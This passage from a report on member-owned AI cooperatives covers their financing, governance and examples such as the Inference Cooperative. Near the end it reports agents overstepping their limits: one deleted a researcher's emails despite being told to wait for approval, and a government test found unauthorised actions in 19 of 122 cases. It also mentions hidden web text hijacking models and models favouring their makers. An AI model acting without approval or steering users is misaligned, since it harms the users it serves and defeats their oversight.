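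None of this is law yet. In June 2026, two committees of the European Parliament agreed on a draft with new rules on data intermediaries, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states settled their own position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and still had to negotiate with Parliament.

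Abolishing the separate-entity rule would help a cooperative that wanted to look after its members' data and run their assistant in one organisation, and it would help a large AI company in the same way. A reliable label might matter more to users, but someone would have to check the firms that used it.

### Institutions that kept the ventures going

Even a well-run data cooperative holds only one of the things an AI system needs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, classifies collectively run AI projects by whether they share data, computing power, models, knowledge or energy. He places data trusts and data cooperatives in the first group and public supercomputing programmes in the second, and lists the shortage of computing power among the main constraints on the field. A data cooperative without computing power can supply data for AI but has to accept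 the terms of whoever does the training.

The ventures described here needed more than computing power, though. Universities and hospitals back MIDATA. The Kerala platform began with a cooperative bank that already served more than 1,000 farmers, and the exchange belongs to credit unions that have their own members. These institutions brought users and money as well as technology. Driver's Seat also ended up at an institution.

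Garrido-Merchán draws on Elinor Ostrom, who won the economics Nobel for her work on how communities manage fisheries, forests and other shared resources. Ostrom found that a shared resource is unstable if people can take from it without contributing. Medical research has this problem because its results help patients who never shared any data. An outside institution can make up for the missing contributions for as long as it stays interested.

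### Would daily use bring members back?

A person has little reason to open a health data account between research projects, but she might use an assistant every day. Offering one would solve several of the problems that held data cooperatives back. She would be paying for something she wanted now, and the cooperative could reserve the service for members, which MIDATA does not do. Her data would build up as she worked, without forms or uploads.

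An AI assistant probably wouldn't get members of a data cooperative to vote. Credit union members use their cards all the time, but few vote. Weak participation in data cooperatives seems to have two causes: people have little occasion to use the service, and one vote among thousands changes little. An assistant would remove only the first cause.

A member-owned assistant could make members less attentive to their data. Hardjono and Pentland's cooperative asks for permission each time, which is tiring but keeps people aware of what they are sharing. An assistant gathers information during ordinary conversation, and most members would probably agree to this once, when they signed up. In practice, it might work more like a data trust, with members relying on the loyalty of whoever controls the stored data.

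Daily use, however, would make the pooled records valuable in a way that health data accounts are not. Suppose 500 members ask for car insurance in a year and the assistant recommends the same insurer to 300 of them, although that insurer had the best offer for only 100 of the 300. No member could discover this from her own conversation. A program sent to each member's store, as Hardjono and Pentland propose, could return just the two totals, and the cooperative could see that something was wrong without reading anyone's chats. If the 200 who were sent to a worse offer each overpaid by $40, they lost $8,000 together, or $16 for each of the 500 who asked. That is more than the $10 per member in User Cooperative's threshold.

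The check would work only if the assistant also recorded the offers it didn't recommend. An investor-owned provider could run the same check but would have less reason to act on the result. Members could also benefit without owning the assistant. A data cooperative could collect recommendations from people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or any other assistant and compare them with that day's prices.

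## How cooperatives have paid for expensive infrastructure

Most data cooperatives ran short of money even though they bought little equipment, and an AI assistant needs a great deal of computing power. An investor-owned firm can raise money by selling shares to non-users who hope to resell them for more. A traditional cooperative can't, because only its users can own it, and a member who leaves typically gets back what she paid to join but no part of the reserves. Credit unions, for example, start with little or no capital and build it up slowly from retained profit, as DeYoung and colleagues describe.

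Suppose the board of an AI cooperative proposes to charge every member $60 for servers that would cut each member's dues by $20 a year for five years. A member who stays all five years would save $100, but one who expects to leave after two would save only $40, so she votes against it. If most members expect to stay for less than three years, the proposal fails even though the servers would save more than they cost.

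### Why members invest too little

Economists call this the horizon problem. *Beginning to Inform the Theory of the Cooperative Firm* (Cook and Iliopoulos, 1999) traces it and four other problems to vaguely defined ownership rights.

| Problem | How it could arise in an AI cooperative |
|---|---|
| Free riding | People who join next year use servers that this year's members paid for |
| Horizon | Members who expect to leave soon prefer lower dues to new servers |
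| Portfolio | A cautious member can't sell her stake when the board makes a risky investment |
| Control | No share price falls when managers waste money |
| Influence | Programmers lobby for the equipment that suits programmers |

The influence problem also arises in farming. *The Internal Organization of the Cooperative Firm* (Iliopoulos and Cook, 1999) gives the example of a supply cooperative planning a fertiliser plant, where each member lobbies for a site that would cut their own transport costs.

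These problems seem to matter in practice. *An Ownership Rights Typology of Cooperative Models* (Chaddad and Cook, 2002) cites research that found farm cooperatives' long-term growth to be "low, perhaps even zero" and their investment limited by available money. But cooperatives can still operate expensive equipment. Some of the largest American farm supply cooperatives refine oil, and their members are businesses that expect to buy fuel for decades.

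Starting a cooperative can be harder than keeping one going. *Financing and Access in Cooperatives* (Rey and Tirole, 2007) models a cooperative in which each person belongs for two years and a group of the same size joins every year. The cooperative must pay for each year's technology a year in advance. Members split the cost equally, and newcomers pay no entry fee.

Suppose the technology costs $100 a year for each person in a group, gives each user a benefit of $120 a year, and people value next year's money at 90% of today's. Two groups use it at once, so $100 buys benefits worth 0.9 × $240, or $216. The founders would still lose by paying for it:

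founders' gain = 0.9 × ($120 − $50) − $100 = −$37

Each founder pays $100 in the first year, when there is nothing to use. In the second year, founders each receive $120 of benefit, pay half the cost of the next investment, and leave. Later members do much better because the technology already exists when they join, and it is in their interest to keep paying for it. On these figures, a single gift of $37 per founder would start a cooperative that could then support itself.

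Founders could instead recover their money by charging newcomers an entry fee. In the model, they take all the value that later members would have received, just as an investor would. High fees may also deter people who have to invest before they benefit. Someone who spends months building routines around an assistant has reason to fear that the existing members will later charge her more, as banks once feared Bank of America's control of Visa. A binding promise of equal treatment would reassure her, but it would remove the founders' reward.

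Outside money causes other problems. If a cooperative borrows and some members leave, the rest must cover the repayments, which gives them a reason to leave too. Outside shareholders without control risk members using up the firm's value on needlessly expensive services for themselves. Rey and Tirole conclude that investors will usually want some say over prices, which in an AI cooperative could mean a say over commissions.

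### Power lines and federal loans

In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American farms had no electricity, because private utilities saw little profit in running long lines to a few customers. The federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money for the lines, and farmers formed cooperatives to borrow it. A 1936 law authorized loans for up to 25 years at roughly the interest rate the government itself paid. In 1944 Congress fixed the rate at 2% and extended repayment to 35 years. Members typically paid a few dollars to join, so nearly all the capital came from the loans.

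The government took no shares or votes in return, but it did impose conditions, including a rule that a borrower couldn't sell its system without federal approval until it had repaid the loan. Such a rule would protect an AI cooperative from conversion to investor ownership better than a members' vote with 2% turnout.

Cheap loans paid for the power lines. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had electricity, and the cooperatives still serve about 42 million people, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The loans did not produce active members, as the cooperatives' low turnout shows.

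Lending to an AI cooperative would be riskier than lending to an electric cooperative. A power line lasts for decades, and a household can't easily get its electricity elsewhere, so the lender could count on steady payments. A subscriber to an assistant can leave within a month, and AI servers may be outdated before the cooperative has paid for them.

### A data centre owned by banks

GAD, a cooperative in Münster, ran computer systems for local German cooperative banks. By the end of 2008 it served 447 banks and had about 1,500 employees, ten IBM mainframes and group revenue of €613 million, according to the Geographische Kommission für Westfalen's *Die GAD eG in Münster*. Group revenue averaged about €1.4 million per bank, but some of it came from sales by GAD's subsidiaries to other customers.

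The banks owned GAD and were its main customers, so they ultimately bore its costs through their shares and fees. Under German law, a member that leaves a cooperative normally recovers its paid-in shares but has no claim on the general reserves. This rule also discourages individuals from investing. But a bank needs its accounts processed every day, and changing systems is expensive, so it has a longer investment horizon than someone with a monthly subscription.

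Even so, the banks were reluctant to pay for large projects. Fiducia, a similar company, served cooperative banks in southern and eastern Germany with its own software, so the banks went on paying for two sets of software. In 2005 GAD's chief executive said the banks had opposed moving everyone to one system because they couldn't finance it at the time, according to the newsletter bank intern (2005). GAD also said it had cut its prices to pass on the savings from earlier mergers, the trade magazine Genossenschaften für Rheinland und Westfalen (2005) reported.

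GAD and Fiducia began merger talks in 2006, broke them off twice, and merged in 2015, according to Heineberg (2019). The merged group's profit fell from €31.1 million in 2017 to €6.5 million in 2018, partly because the group compensated banks for moving to the common system. The new firm was a stock company, but the cooperative banks kept control through holding companies that owned about 91% of it, according to Fiducia & GAD's 2019 accounts.

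Member ownership therefore survived, but decisions were slow and a long chain of votes separated a bank's customers from the data centre. The owners were also unusually strong financially. Germany's 646 cooperative banks earned €9.5 billion before tax in 2025 and had €69 billion of equity, according to their association, BVR (2026). A new AI cooperative would lack comparable resources unless existing cooperatives founded it together.

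### The drivers who lost their app

The Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing firm in New York, started with very little. It is a worker cooperative, owned by its drivers, but like an AI cooperative it had to pay for costly software that investor-owned rivals already had. Tortorici (2026) reconstructs its history in *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* from 16 interviews, internal messages and months of observation.

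The cooperative raised $300,000 from foundations and $1.6 million through crowdfunding. Its bylaws gave staff two board seats and riders an advisory role. Drivers, managers and engineers later fought over control, with little sign of pressure from the funders.

In 2022, its first full year, the cooperative took in $6.1 million from 165,000 trips and spent $600,000 on its app, about $3.60 per trip. The engineers cost $150 to $200 an hour, and drivers earned $20 to $40. The app still had faults that caused drivers to lose work and let contractors withhold payment. By December 2023, according to a driver's message, engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, about as much as the cooperative had left after paying its drivers.

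Erik Forman, a founder who had led the project, left the board in October 2023 and continued to develop the app with the engineers through a new company. The cooperative stopped paying for the Google service that the app relied on. According to Tortorici, this left the cooperative without an app. It had recruited 12,000 drivers, but in the summer of 2024 only about 100 were working, half of them part-time or occasionally. They took subcontracted trips from the city's transport service for disabled people and used another company's dispatch software. Split among 100 drivers, the old engineering bill would have been $500 each a month.

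Drivers in Minneapolis and Colorado began using the app, and by September 2025 the New York cooperative had it back. Tortorici thinks the cost of the platform was decisive, but he accepts that a single case can't separate the effects of too little money from those of mistakes in management. Some drivers thought the cooperative had overpaid its engineers. Either way, a cooperative should own the code of any software it pays for, so that the builders can't leave with it. For the same reason, it should own any adapted model or archive of members' conversations.

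The cooperative was well funded compared with similar ventures. Tortorici (2026) surveyed 27 active platform cooperatives for *Un'alternativa al capitalismo digitale?*. Fourteen had received $100,000 or less in investment since they began, and only three had received more than $1 million. The surveyed cooperatives ranked access to finance as their biggest problem.

### Sources of money and their effect on control

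An AI cooperative could combine several kinds of funding, which differ in how quickly they raise money and in what they cost the members.

| Source | Effect on member control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dues and retained surplus | None | Slow, and short-term members resist it |
| Refundable member capital | None if votes stay equal | The cooperative must repay people just as they leave |
| Member loans | Lenders may set conditions | Departures make repayment harder for those who stay |
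| Tradable member shares | Newcomers must buy their way in | Members can profit by selling the whole firm |
| Non-voting shares for outsiders | No votes lost, but pressure for profit | Investors fear that members will keep the gains |
| Outside investors in a subsidiary | Members share control of whatever it owns | The subsidiary may own the most important part |
| Federation of existing cooperatives | Individuals vote only indirectly | Slow agreement among many boards |
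| Public loans | The lender's conditions apply | Political support and good security |
| Grants | The donor influences the priorities | The money usually runs out |

Farm cooperatives have the most experience with member capital. Dairy Farmers of America asks members for capital in proportion to the milk they deliver. When Chaddad and Cook described the system, the target was $1.75 per hundredweight, and the cooperative collected it gradually by holding back part of members' milk payments and refunds. An AI cooperative that set aside $1 a month from each of 100,000 members would collect $6 million in five years. Each member's $60 would be refundable, so the fund could run out if many members left at once.

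Tradable shares solve that problem because a departing member sells them to another member and the cooperative keeps its capital. Dakota Growers Pasta, founded in 1992, sold wheat farmers shares that each carried the right and duty to deliver one bushel a year. The shares originally cost $3.89 and were selling for $7.50 to $11.50 by the late 1990s, according to Cook and Iliopoulos. The cooperative had become one of the three largest American pasta makers, but it converted to an ordinary corporation in 2002, and the Canadian grain company Viterra bought it in 2010. Members have a stronger reason to sell the firm when their shares can rise in value. Subscribers to an AI assistant would have less reason than farmers to keep the firm, because they supply nothing and could sign up elsewhere.

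When a cooperative sells non-voting shares to outsiders or lets them invest in a subsidiary, its members keep their votes. But this brings back some of the conflict between investors and users that user ownership is meant to remove. For example, if investors owned half of a subsidiary that ran the cooperative's shopping tools, they would profit from commissions on members' purchases.

Public loans and grants are probably the best way to cover the founders' loss in Rey and Tirole's model, because a public body that wants an honest assistant doesn't need a return from commissions. READ-COOP, a European cooperative whose software reads handwritten documents, grew out of two research projects that received €10.6 million from the EU. Public money can also pay for a model that anyone may use. Two Swiss federal institutes of technology trained the open model Apertus on public infrastructure, so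 a cooperative could run it without paying for its training.

### What $18 million a year buys

A cooperative with 100,000 members paying $15 a month takes in $18 million a year. If it spends $6 million on inference, $6 million on 30 employees, and $4.2 million on tools, audits, insurance, payment fees and other expenses, it has a 10% surplus of $1.8 million left for investment.

The prices below are assumed round numbers, which a real cooperative would replace with its suppliers' quotes. The chips are the specialised processors that run AI models.

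| Project | Assumptions | Cost | Years of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting inference | 5 million tokens per member a month, at $1 per million | $6 million a year | Already in the budget |
| Adapting an open-weight model | Ten trial runs on 64 chips for two weeks, at $3 per chip per hour, and four specialists at $250,000 each | $1.6 million | 0.9 |
| Owning a small cluster | 16 servers at $400,000 each, before power and staff | $6.4 million | 3.6 |
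| Training a leading model | 10²⁶ operations on chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, at $3 an hour | $83 million for the final run | 46 |

Members could therefore afford to write the instructions, choose the tools, store their own data and rent inference. They could also adapt a model about once a year, and most of that cost would be for people. Buying a cluster is possible but risky. Even at the old rural electric rate of 2% from a public lender, repaying $6.4 million over four years would take $1.7 million a year, almost the whole surplus. Over 35 years the payments would be only $256,000 a year, but the servers would be obsolete long before the loan was repaid. Owning servers would save some rent, but the cooperative would still have to rent more at busy times or leave its own machines idle at night.

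The budget also has little room for error. If members used twice as many tokens, inference would cost $12 million and the surplus would become a loss of $4.2 million. Each member who leaves takes away $180 a year in dues but saves the cooperative only $60 in inference, so losing 15,000 members would eliminate the surplus. A cooperative with a loan to repay would then have to raise dues, which would drive out more members.

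The cooperative can't afford to train a leading model. The $83 million excludes failed experiments and researchers' pay, which can cost more than the final run. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $4.9 million an hour, so the cooperative's annual surplus would cover 22 minutes of that loss. It also includes the cost of serving free users and much else, so it isn't the price of a model, but it indicates what a competitor can spend.

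A federation could do more. One percent of the German cooperative banks' 2025 profit would be €95 million, enough for the final run in the table. Their members would probably not want to spend it that way while they can download other people's models for free. The investment would make more sense as insurance in case developers stop publishing open-weight models.

### Would last year's quality be enough?

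The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Within 18 months it cost 0.04 cents, a much steeper fall than the average.

Suppose a member's monthly use would cost $65 on today's best model. If prices fall at the average rate, the same quality would cost $5 a year later, which is what the cooperative budgets for each member. The cooperative could then offer roughly what the leading companies offered a year earlier, without training a model of its own. Falling prices also favour renting servers over buying them, because part of the saving comes from better chips, which the owner of an old server would have to buy, although she could download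 better models.

Falling prices won't help as much if members use more tokens. An agent working through a long task can use many times more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, and if members used 13 times as many tokens, the year's saving would disappear. The best models also keep improving, so the cooperative could stay a year behind indefinitely.

Whether members would mind depends on the work. To compare insurance quotes, a model has to read the exclusions correctly and report them honestly. A stronger model adds little beyond that, while a hidden commission can still cost the driver $40. But if the newest model finishes a job that last year's model can't, it may save a programmer several hours, which are worth far more than $15. She would probably keep a subscription to a leading assistant and use the cooperative's for purchases and private matters, much as many credit union members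 also have a bank account.

The cooperative would then be competing for a second subscription, and against free assistants that carry advertising. If a steered purchase costs a member $40, an honest assistant would have to prevent more than four of them a year to cover dues of $15 a month, or $180 a year, from those savings alone. Few people buy insurance, flights or appliances that often. Members who also used the assistant for everyday work would get more for their dues, but a year-old model is most likely to disappoint them on that work. A narrower service that only checked large purchases would need far less inference and could charge perhaps $3 a month, or $36 a year, which one avoided mistake would cover.

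## The first AI cooperatives

A cooperative that rents its models and servers needs little money to start. Nathan Schneider started one, the Inference Cooperative, in the autumn of 2026. It gives its members a chat app, API access for their own software, and a vote. Most of the evidence about it comes from Schneider and the cooperative's own documents, and founders are also the main source on most of the other ventures described here. Founders are reliable about prices and rules, but they have reasons to be optimistic about everything else.

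Schneider had wanted something bigger, but talks about his university cooperative were dragging on, and he wanted a project for Trebor Scholz's course "AI Without Bosses," which he had joined. In late September he registered the address inference.coop with the cooperative movement's domain registry, which checks that each applicant is a cooperative or is trying to become one. A basic imitation of ChatGPT was running within a day or two because he and an AI agent were connecting existing open-source programs.

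Schneider chose inference because its cost rises with use. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so someone has to pay before there are any members. Rented inference for 50 people costs roughly a fiftieth as much as it does for 2,500. Renting by the token also mostly avoids the year of advance payment that causes the founders' loss in Rey and Tirole's model. Schneider also calls inference a commodity, so the cooperative can easily change suppliers, but anyone else can sell the same thing.

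### Hosts and models

While testing hosts that summer, Schneider found some that ran on renewable energy and some that protected privacy, but none that offered everything he wanted. The cooperative therefore uses three hosts, and members choose both a host and a model.

| Host | What protects a member's prompts | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Sealed hardware that neither the host nor the cooperative can read while the model runs | Source undisclosed |
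| GreenPT | The host's promises and EU data rules | 100% renewable |
| Regolo | A written promise not to store or reuse prompts | 100% renewable |

New chats use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run by GreenPT, by default, according to the Inference Cooperative's catalogue. Members who keep this default get renewable power, but their privacy depends on a promise, although Tinfoil runs the same model in sealed hardware. DeepSeek is also one of four companies whose models Finke and Casper found to favour their maker, though that finding may not hold for this version.

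The other choices include large Chinese open-weight models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the Swiss public model Apertus. Schneider concedes that the models are "still stained by stolen data and dirty energy" and hopes to demand better as the cooperative's buying power grows. The catalogue rates hosts on privacy and energy. A member would need a test like the flight-booking experiment, run on the cooperative's own assistant, to learn whether a model would steer her towards the $640 insurance policy.

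### Rules made by fifty people

The first charter gave Schneider all the power but required this to change once the cooperative had 50 members. It reached 50 in about a month, and the members then agreed to a new charter that lets them adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. User Cooperative, the planned web browser, would not give its members power until it has 1.5 million of them.

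On 25 November, members of the Inference Cooperative approved the remit of a group that looks for better servers, according to the cooperative's *Compute Working Group*. Any change of computing supplier needs the members' approval, and if they can't reach consensus on a proposal, the group goes dormant until there is demand. The group's tasks include maintaining hardware that the cooperative owns, though owning hardware would cost far more than renting at the cooperative's current size.

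Small decisions take effort too. In *Decide whether web search should be on by default*, jbwexler (2026) asked other members whether new chats should search the web by default. He thought most newcomers would expect it. Another member objected that web pages can contain hidden text that a model follows as an instruction, so people should turn search on themselves, knowing the risk. A third found that the settings file already seemed to turn search on by default, although it was off when he opened a new chat. He suspected that the cooperative was running a different version of the file.

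That confusion matters more than the question, because a vote changes nothing if the running software doesn't follow it. In a cooperative of 50, someone happened to read the code. Schneider says some members are cybersecurity experts and others contribute code, and such people are much more common among a venture's first members than among those who join once it has 10,000. Turnout in older cooperatives falls steeply as they grow, so lively debate in the first two months is weak evidence of how active members will be in later years.

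### A cooperative inside a nonprofit

Legally, the cooperative is a project of Metagov, a nonprofit that studies online governance. Metagov is its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor generally receives money and signs contracts for a project that is not itself a legal entity.

Members of the Inference Cooperative have only half of what Hansmann calls ownership. The charter gives them control, but they have no claim on a surplus because a nonprofit can't distribute its earnings. They can't receive patronage refunds or vote to turn the reserves into shares and sell them. Schneider counts these legal restrictions as an advantage, and they do guard against demutualisation, much as the conditions on federal loans did for electric cooperatives.

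The members' power depends on Metagov honouring the charter, which is a weakness because Schneider helps to lead Metagov. If members dismissed him against his will, they would rely on his colleagues to enforce the decision. Nothing suggests that he would resist, and he wrote the clause that gave up his own power. Still, a bigger cooperative would want a legal home that its manager doesn't help to run.

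The Inference Cooperative also depends on its general manager in practical ways. An agent called Inferencebot does much of the daily work, including monitoring, backups and handling memberships. According to the cooperative's *Agentic systems*, only the general manager and one other named account may give it instructions. Three narrower agents help with infrastructure, design and social media, and each may use at most $5 of inference in 30 days. Such a small service probably couldn't run without these agents. If 50 members pay an average of $10 a month, they bring in $500, which would pay for about three hours of work by the engineers the Drivers Cooperative hired in New York. A new general manager would inherit a system that one person and his agents built.

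### Fifteen dollars of use for five

Dues start at $5 a month, and each member chooses what to pay. The Inference Cooperative's *AI, governed together* says that many pay $15. Every member gets the same $15 monthly allowance for the chat app and her own software. If a share *q* of the members pays $5 and the rest pay $15, then

share of the full allowance that dues cover = (15 − 10*q*) ÷ 15

If half pay $5, dues cover two-thirds of the allowance before any other cost. If 80% do, dues cover 47%. The cooperative survives this only because most people don't use their whole allowance. For 100 members, half paying $5 and half $15, and assuming that the cooperative counts use at what it pays the hosts, the monthly accounts would be:

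| Average use per member | Dues | Inference | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| $10 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $15 | $1,000 | $1,500 | −$500 |

The first row matches the $5 of inference per member in the earlier budget for a cooperative of 100,000. Card fees come out of the amounts in the last column. A typical fee of about 3% plus 30 cents would take 45 cents, or 9%, from a $5 payment.

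The offer may attract too many heavy users and too few light ones. A programmer whose agents use the whole allowance saves $10 a month by paying $5, while someone who asks a few questions a week might use 50 cents' worth and overpay even at the minimum. If the heavy users stay and the light users leave, the cooperative's average cost per member rises. Members who run out can buy credits, which helps, but the credits never expire, so the cooperative owes members that service until they use them.

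Among 50 people who meet on video calls, goodwill may be enough to keep the well-off paying $15. The cooperative expects that it will have to change its prices as use grows, and members will decide how. That vote will set programmers against occasional users, and it will test member control better than the vote on a working group.

The cooperative also has to compete with the big AI companies, which heavily subsidise their subscriptions. The companies do this partly as marketing, according to *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026). The June analysis found that a subscriber to a $200 Claude plan could use $8,000 worth of tokens, or 40 times the plan's price. A member of the Inference Cooperative who pays $5 can get at most three times her money's worth, at the other members' expense. A company with shareholders can also sell cheap access to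 the same open models. Command Code's *MOAT membership* offers more than 100 of them at what it calls wholesale prices for $5 a month and compares itself to Costco, a shareholder-owned chain of shops that calls its customers "members".

A person who wants cheap tokens has little reason to join the cooperative. It offers members a choice of hosts vetted for privacy and energy use, a say in the rules, and no owner who would profit from steering them. It has operated for only two months, so it's too early to tell how many people will keep paying for these benefits.

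### The Public AI Inference Utility

Schneider also advised the founders of the Public AI Inference Utility, which he calls a consumer cooperative. It opened in September 2025 alongside Apertus and gives the public access to models built by national institutions. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) page compares it to a water or electric utility.

Its legal form doesn't match Schneider's label. Public AI describes the utility as a nonprofit, open-source project with Metagov as its fiscal sponsor and funding from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Inference Utility*, a directory entry last updated in March 2026, also lists a nonprofit with Metagov as its parent. Neither source mentions members or votes. Its chat users seem to be in much the same position as MIDATA's account holders who never join, except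 that MIDATA offers them membership. The founders may intend to become a cooperative, but until users can elect representatives, the utility is better evidence about donor funding than about user ownership.

The two services also share a parent organization, Metagov, and Schneider was involved in both, so they aren't independent examples. If Metagov ran into trouble, both would need a new legal parent.

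The utility attracted more than 15,000 users, 300 developers and 40 volunteers in its first week, according to Public AI's newsletter. The launch had press coverage around the world that week, and the figures don't show how many people came back. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, says in Public AI's *Become a Model Partner* that a company has used the model to answer questions about taxes in Zurich, with links to sources and few invented facts. Schlag is praising his own model, but users can at least check its tax answers against the linked sources.

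According to Public AI's *Try Apertus*, companies and public institutions donate the computing. The partners include Amazon Web Services, the hosting firm Exoscale and the national supercomputing centres of Switzerland and Australia. When the model-sharing platform Hugging Face added the utility, people could use it there for free. If 15,000 people each used $5 of inference a month, the computing would cost $900,000 a year.

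Amazon's role is in some tension with the case for public AI. *Rewiring Democracy Now*, on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, *Schneier on Security*, contrasts Apertus with the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that depends on Google and Nvidia for computing power. Yet the utility's founders met Amazon through the Apertus team, and Amazon staff helped them calculate how many server clusters they would need, according to Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026). Apertus is public, but the service that offers it to people abroad depends partly on one of the largest investor-owned companies in the world, which has no vote as a donor of computing power but could stop donating it.

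### Other working services, and some plans

The most established AI cooperative, READ-COOP, sells handwriting transcription software called Transkribus rather than an assistant. Tortorici (2026) uses Transkribus as a case of AI under cooperative ownership. Many of READ-COOP's members are archives, libraries and universities, which plan far ahead and have staff who understand the product. An archivist can also check a transcription against the original page, so she needs the protection of ownership less than someone who asks an assistant which insurance to buy. READ-COOP's success is good evidence that a cooperative can sell AI services, but it came after years of public research funding.

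Other projects try to avoid data centres altogether. In co/core, people lend their own computers to run models for one another. Its makers, Graze, call it an experiment "held together with tape", with a single exchange running, and warn people not to trust it with confidential work. In July 2026 a British group planned to use it to run part of an AI cooperative. By September the group had switched to SwarmLLM, which spreads one model over several computers in a room (Belshaw and Watson, 2026, *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*). They still thought the exchange of work between members was worth testing, but they wanted something smaller that people could experience together.

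Existing cooperatives can also commission assistants for their own use. In 2023 the German entrepreneur Felix Weth was planning Cosy AI, a European-level cooperative. Its pilot customer was Smart Germany, a freelancers' cooperative that wanted help answering its members' complicated questions. Co-operative News' *Platform co-op looks to show a better way forward on AI* quotes his estimate that a specialised assistant would cost €2,000 to €3,000 to set up, which even a small cooperative could afford. Weth was "a little shocked" at how hard it was to unite cooperatives behind the project. The Canadian technology cooperative Hypha built a more modest prototype that drafts bylaws for people founding cooperatives. Hypha's *The Other AI* describes it as essentially a prompting tool.

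FinnG has only been announced. Its founder wants people to own an assistant that runs on their own machines. Its *Community-Built AI Cooperative in formation* promises bylaws under which nobody can buy the organisation without every member's consent. This rule would prevent the kind of conversion that ended many mutual insurers. It would also let one member block a rescue by a friendly cooperative, so requiring a large majority instead seems safer.

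Cooperators are meeting about AI more often than they are launching AI services. In 2026 they discussed it at the UK's Co-op Congress (Hadfield, *Co-op Congress*, 2026) and at a training camp in Milan (Co-operative News, *Co-operative AI*, 2026). The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Nov 5* (2026) introduces research into the funding, legal structure and governance of community-owned AI projects, and into whether they can keep their democratic values. Schneider's cooperative is one of the few that such research could follow from the first month. Useful records would include how many members renew after a year, how many vote, what each pays and uses, and how the cooperative's assistant compares with a commercial one on the same shopping questions.

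### Votes that anyone can buy

Some companies use the phrase "user-owned AI" to mean something other than a cooperative. NEAR AI is the best-known example. Its co-founder Illia Polosukhin was one of the researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. NEAR uses the phrase partly to mean that people should control their own data, which is possible under any kind of ownership. The phrase also refers to a tradable token on the NEAR blockchain, a shared public ledger. Holders can vote on the network's affairs by locking up their tokens, and they gain if the price rises, but they don't have to use an assistant.

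Tokens solve some problems that cooperatives struggle with. Early supporters can profit if the project succeeds, which gives them a reason to bear the loss that founders take in Rey and Tirole's model. Like the tradable shares of Dakota Growers Pasta, tokens also let people who leave sell their stake, and a falling price is a sign to managers that something is wrong. But Dakota's shareholders had to deliver wheat, and token holders usually have no such duty.

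The drawback is that anyone who buys more tokens gets more votes. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users who each hold 100 tokens, and an investment fund holds 1.5 million, which gives it 60% of the votes. If the assistant takes the $60 commission on the driver's insurance and shares it among holders, the fund gets $36 and the driver gets about a quarter of a cent towards her $40 loss. The fund has a reason to vote for taking the commission, and it can win the vote alone. In a cooperative that pooled the commission, each member would gain only 0.6 cents, so the majority might not care whether the assistant took it.

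Real projects can be much more lopsided than that. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, reported in 2022 that less than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power across ten major DAOs, which usually vote by token. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger et al., 2023) examined 21 DAOs and also found voting rights highly concentrated. These figures are imprecise, because an exchange's account may hold tokens for thousands of customers, while one investor may use several accounts. The figures also describe DAOs in general, not NEAR, and holdings may have become less concentrated since.

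A project could give each person one vote, however many tokens they hold, but it would then have to make sure that nobody voted through several accounts. The Inference Cooperative has 50 or so members who talk to each other, so it can probably do this by knowing who they are. A service with 15,000 users who signed up in a week would need to check identities, which is expensive and which people who joined for privacy would not welcome.

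## Holding a cooperative's AI agents to account

Members can enforce the rules they vote for only on the parts of an assistant that their cooperative controls. A cooperative that rents servers to run an open-weight model has nearly complete control over its assistant's standing instructions but very little over the websites where its agents shop.

### Control layer by layer

| Layer | What the cooperative can inspect, change or replace | What stays with outsiders |
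|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Test it, retrain a copy or switch to another | Usually the training data, and the decision to release newer versions |
| Inference host | Compare hosts, verify sealed hardware and leave | The machines, the prices and, without sealed hardware, the ability to read prompts |
| Standing instructions | Write and publish every word | Almost nothing, though the model may not follow them |
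| Tools and permissions | Choose the tools, cap spending and require approval | The shops and quote services that the tools reach |
| Stored data | Hold, export and delete it | Copies that hosts, shops and insurers keep |
| Activity logs | Record each step and show it to the member | Records inside other firms' systems |

If a downloaded model favoured one insurer, the cooperative could measure the bias, retrain a copy or choose another model, but it probably couldn't trace the cause. Apertus is an exception, because its developers published their training data and methods.

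Changing hosts is easier, since several may run the same model. Members of the Inference Cooperative can use GLM 5.3 at either Tinfoil or GreenPT, according to its catalogue. Tinfoil's hardware also produces cryptographic proof of which software it is running, and outsiders can check that proof.

The cooperative can publish its standing instructions, but members also need to know that the published text is the one in use. The members who discussed web search couldn't be sure of that. A program could compare the two versions every night and report any difference.

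Outsiders have much more power over an agent's tools. Lin and colleagues point out that a platform can charge for the official connection that agents use, or close it, but can't easily stop an agent that clicks through web pages as a person would. They expect platforms to start altering their pages so that an agent gets stuck or picks a promoted product while a human visitor notices nothing. A cooperative's agent could therefore steer a member without anyone at the cooperative wanting it to. Comparing offers from several sites would give the member some protection.

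Permissions are especially useful because software can enforce them regardless of how the model behaves. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a security researcher at Meta who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but the agent deleted emails anyway. The paper also cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases.

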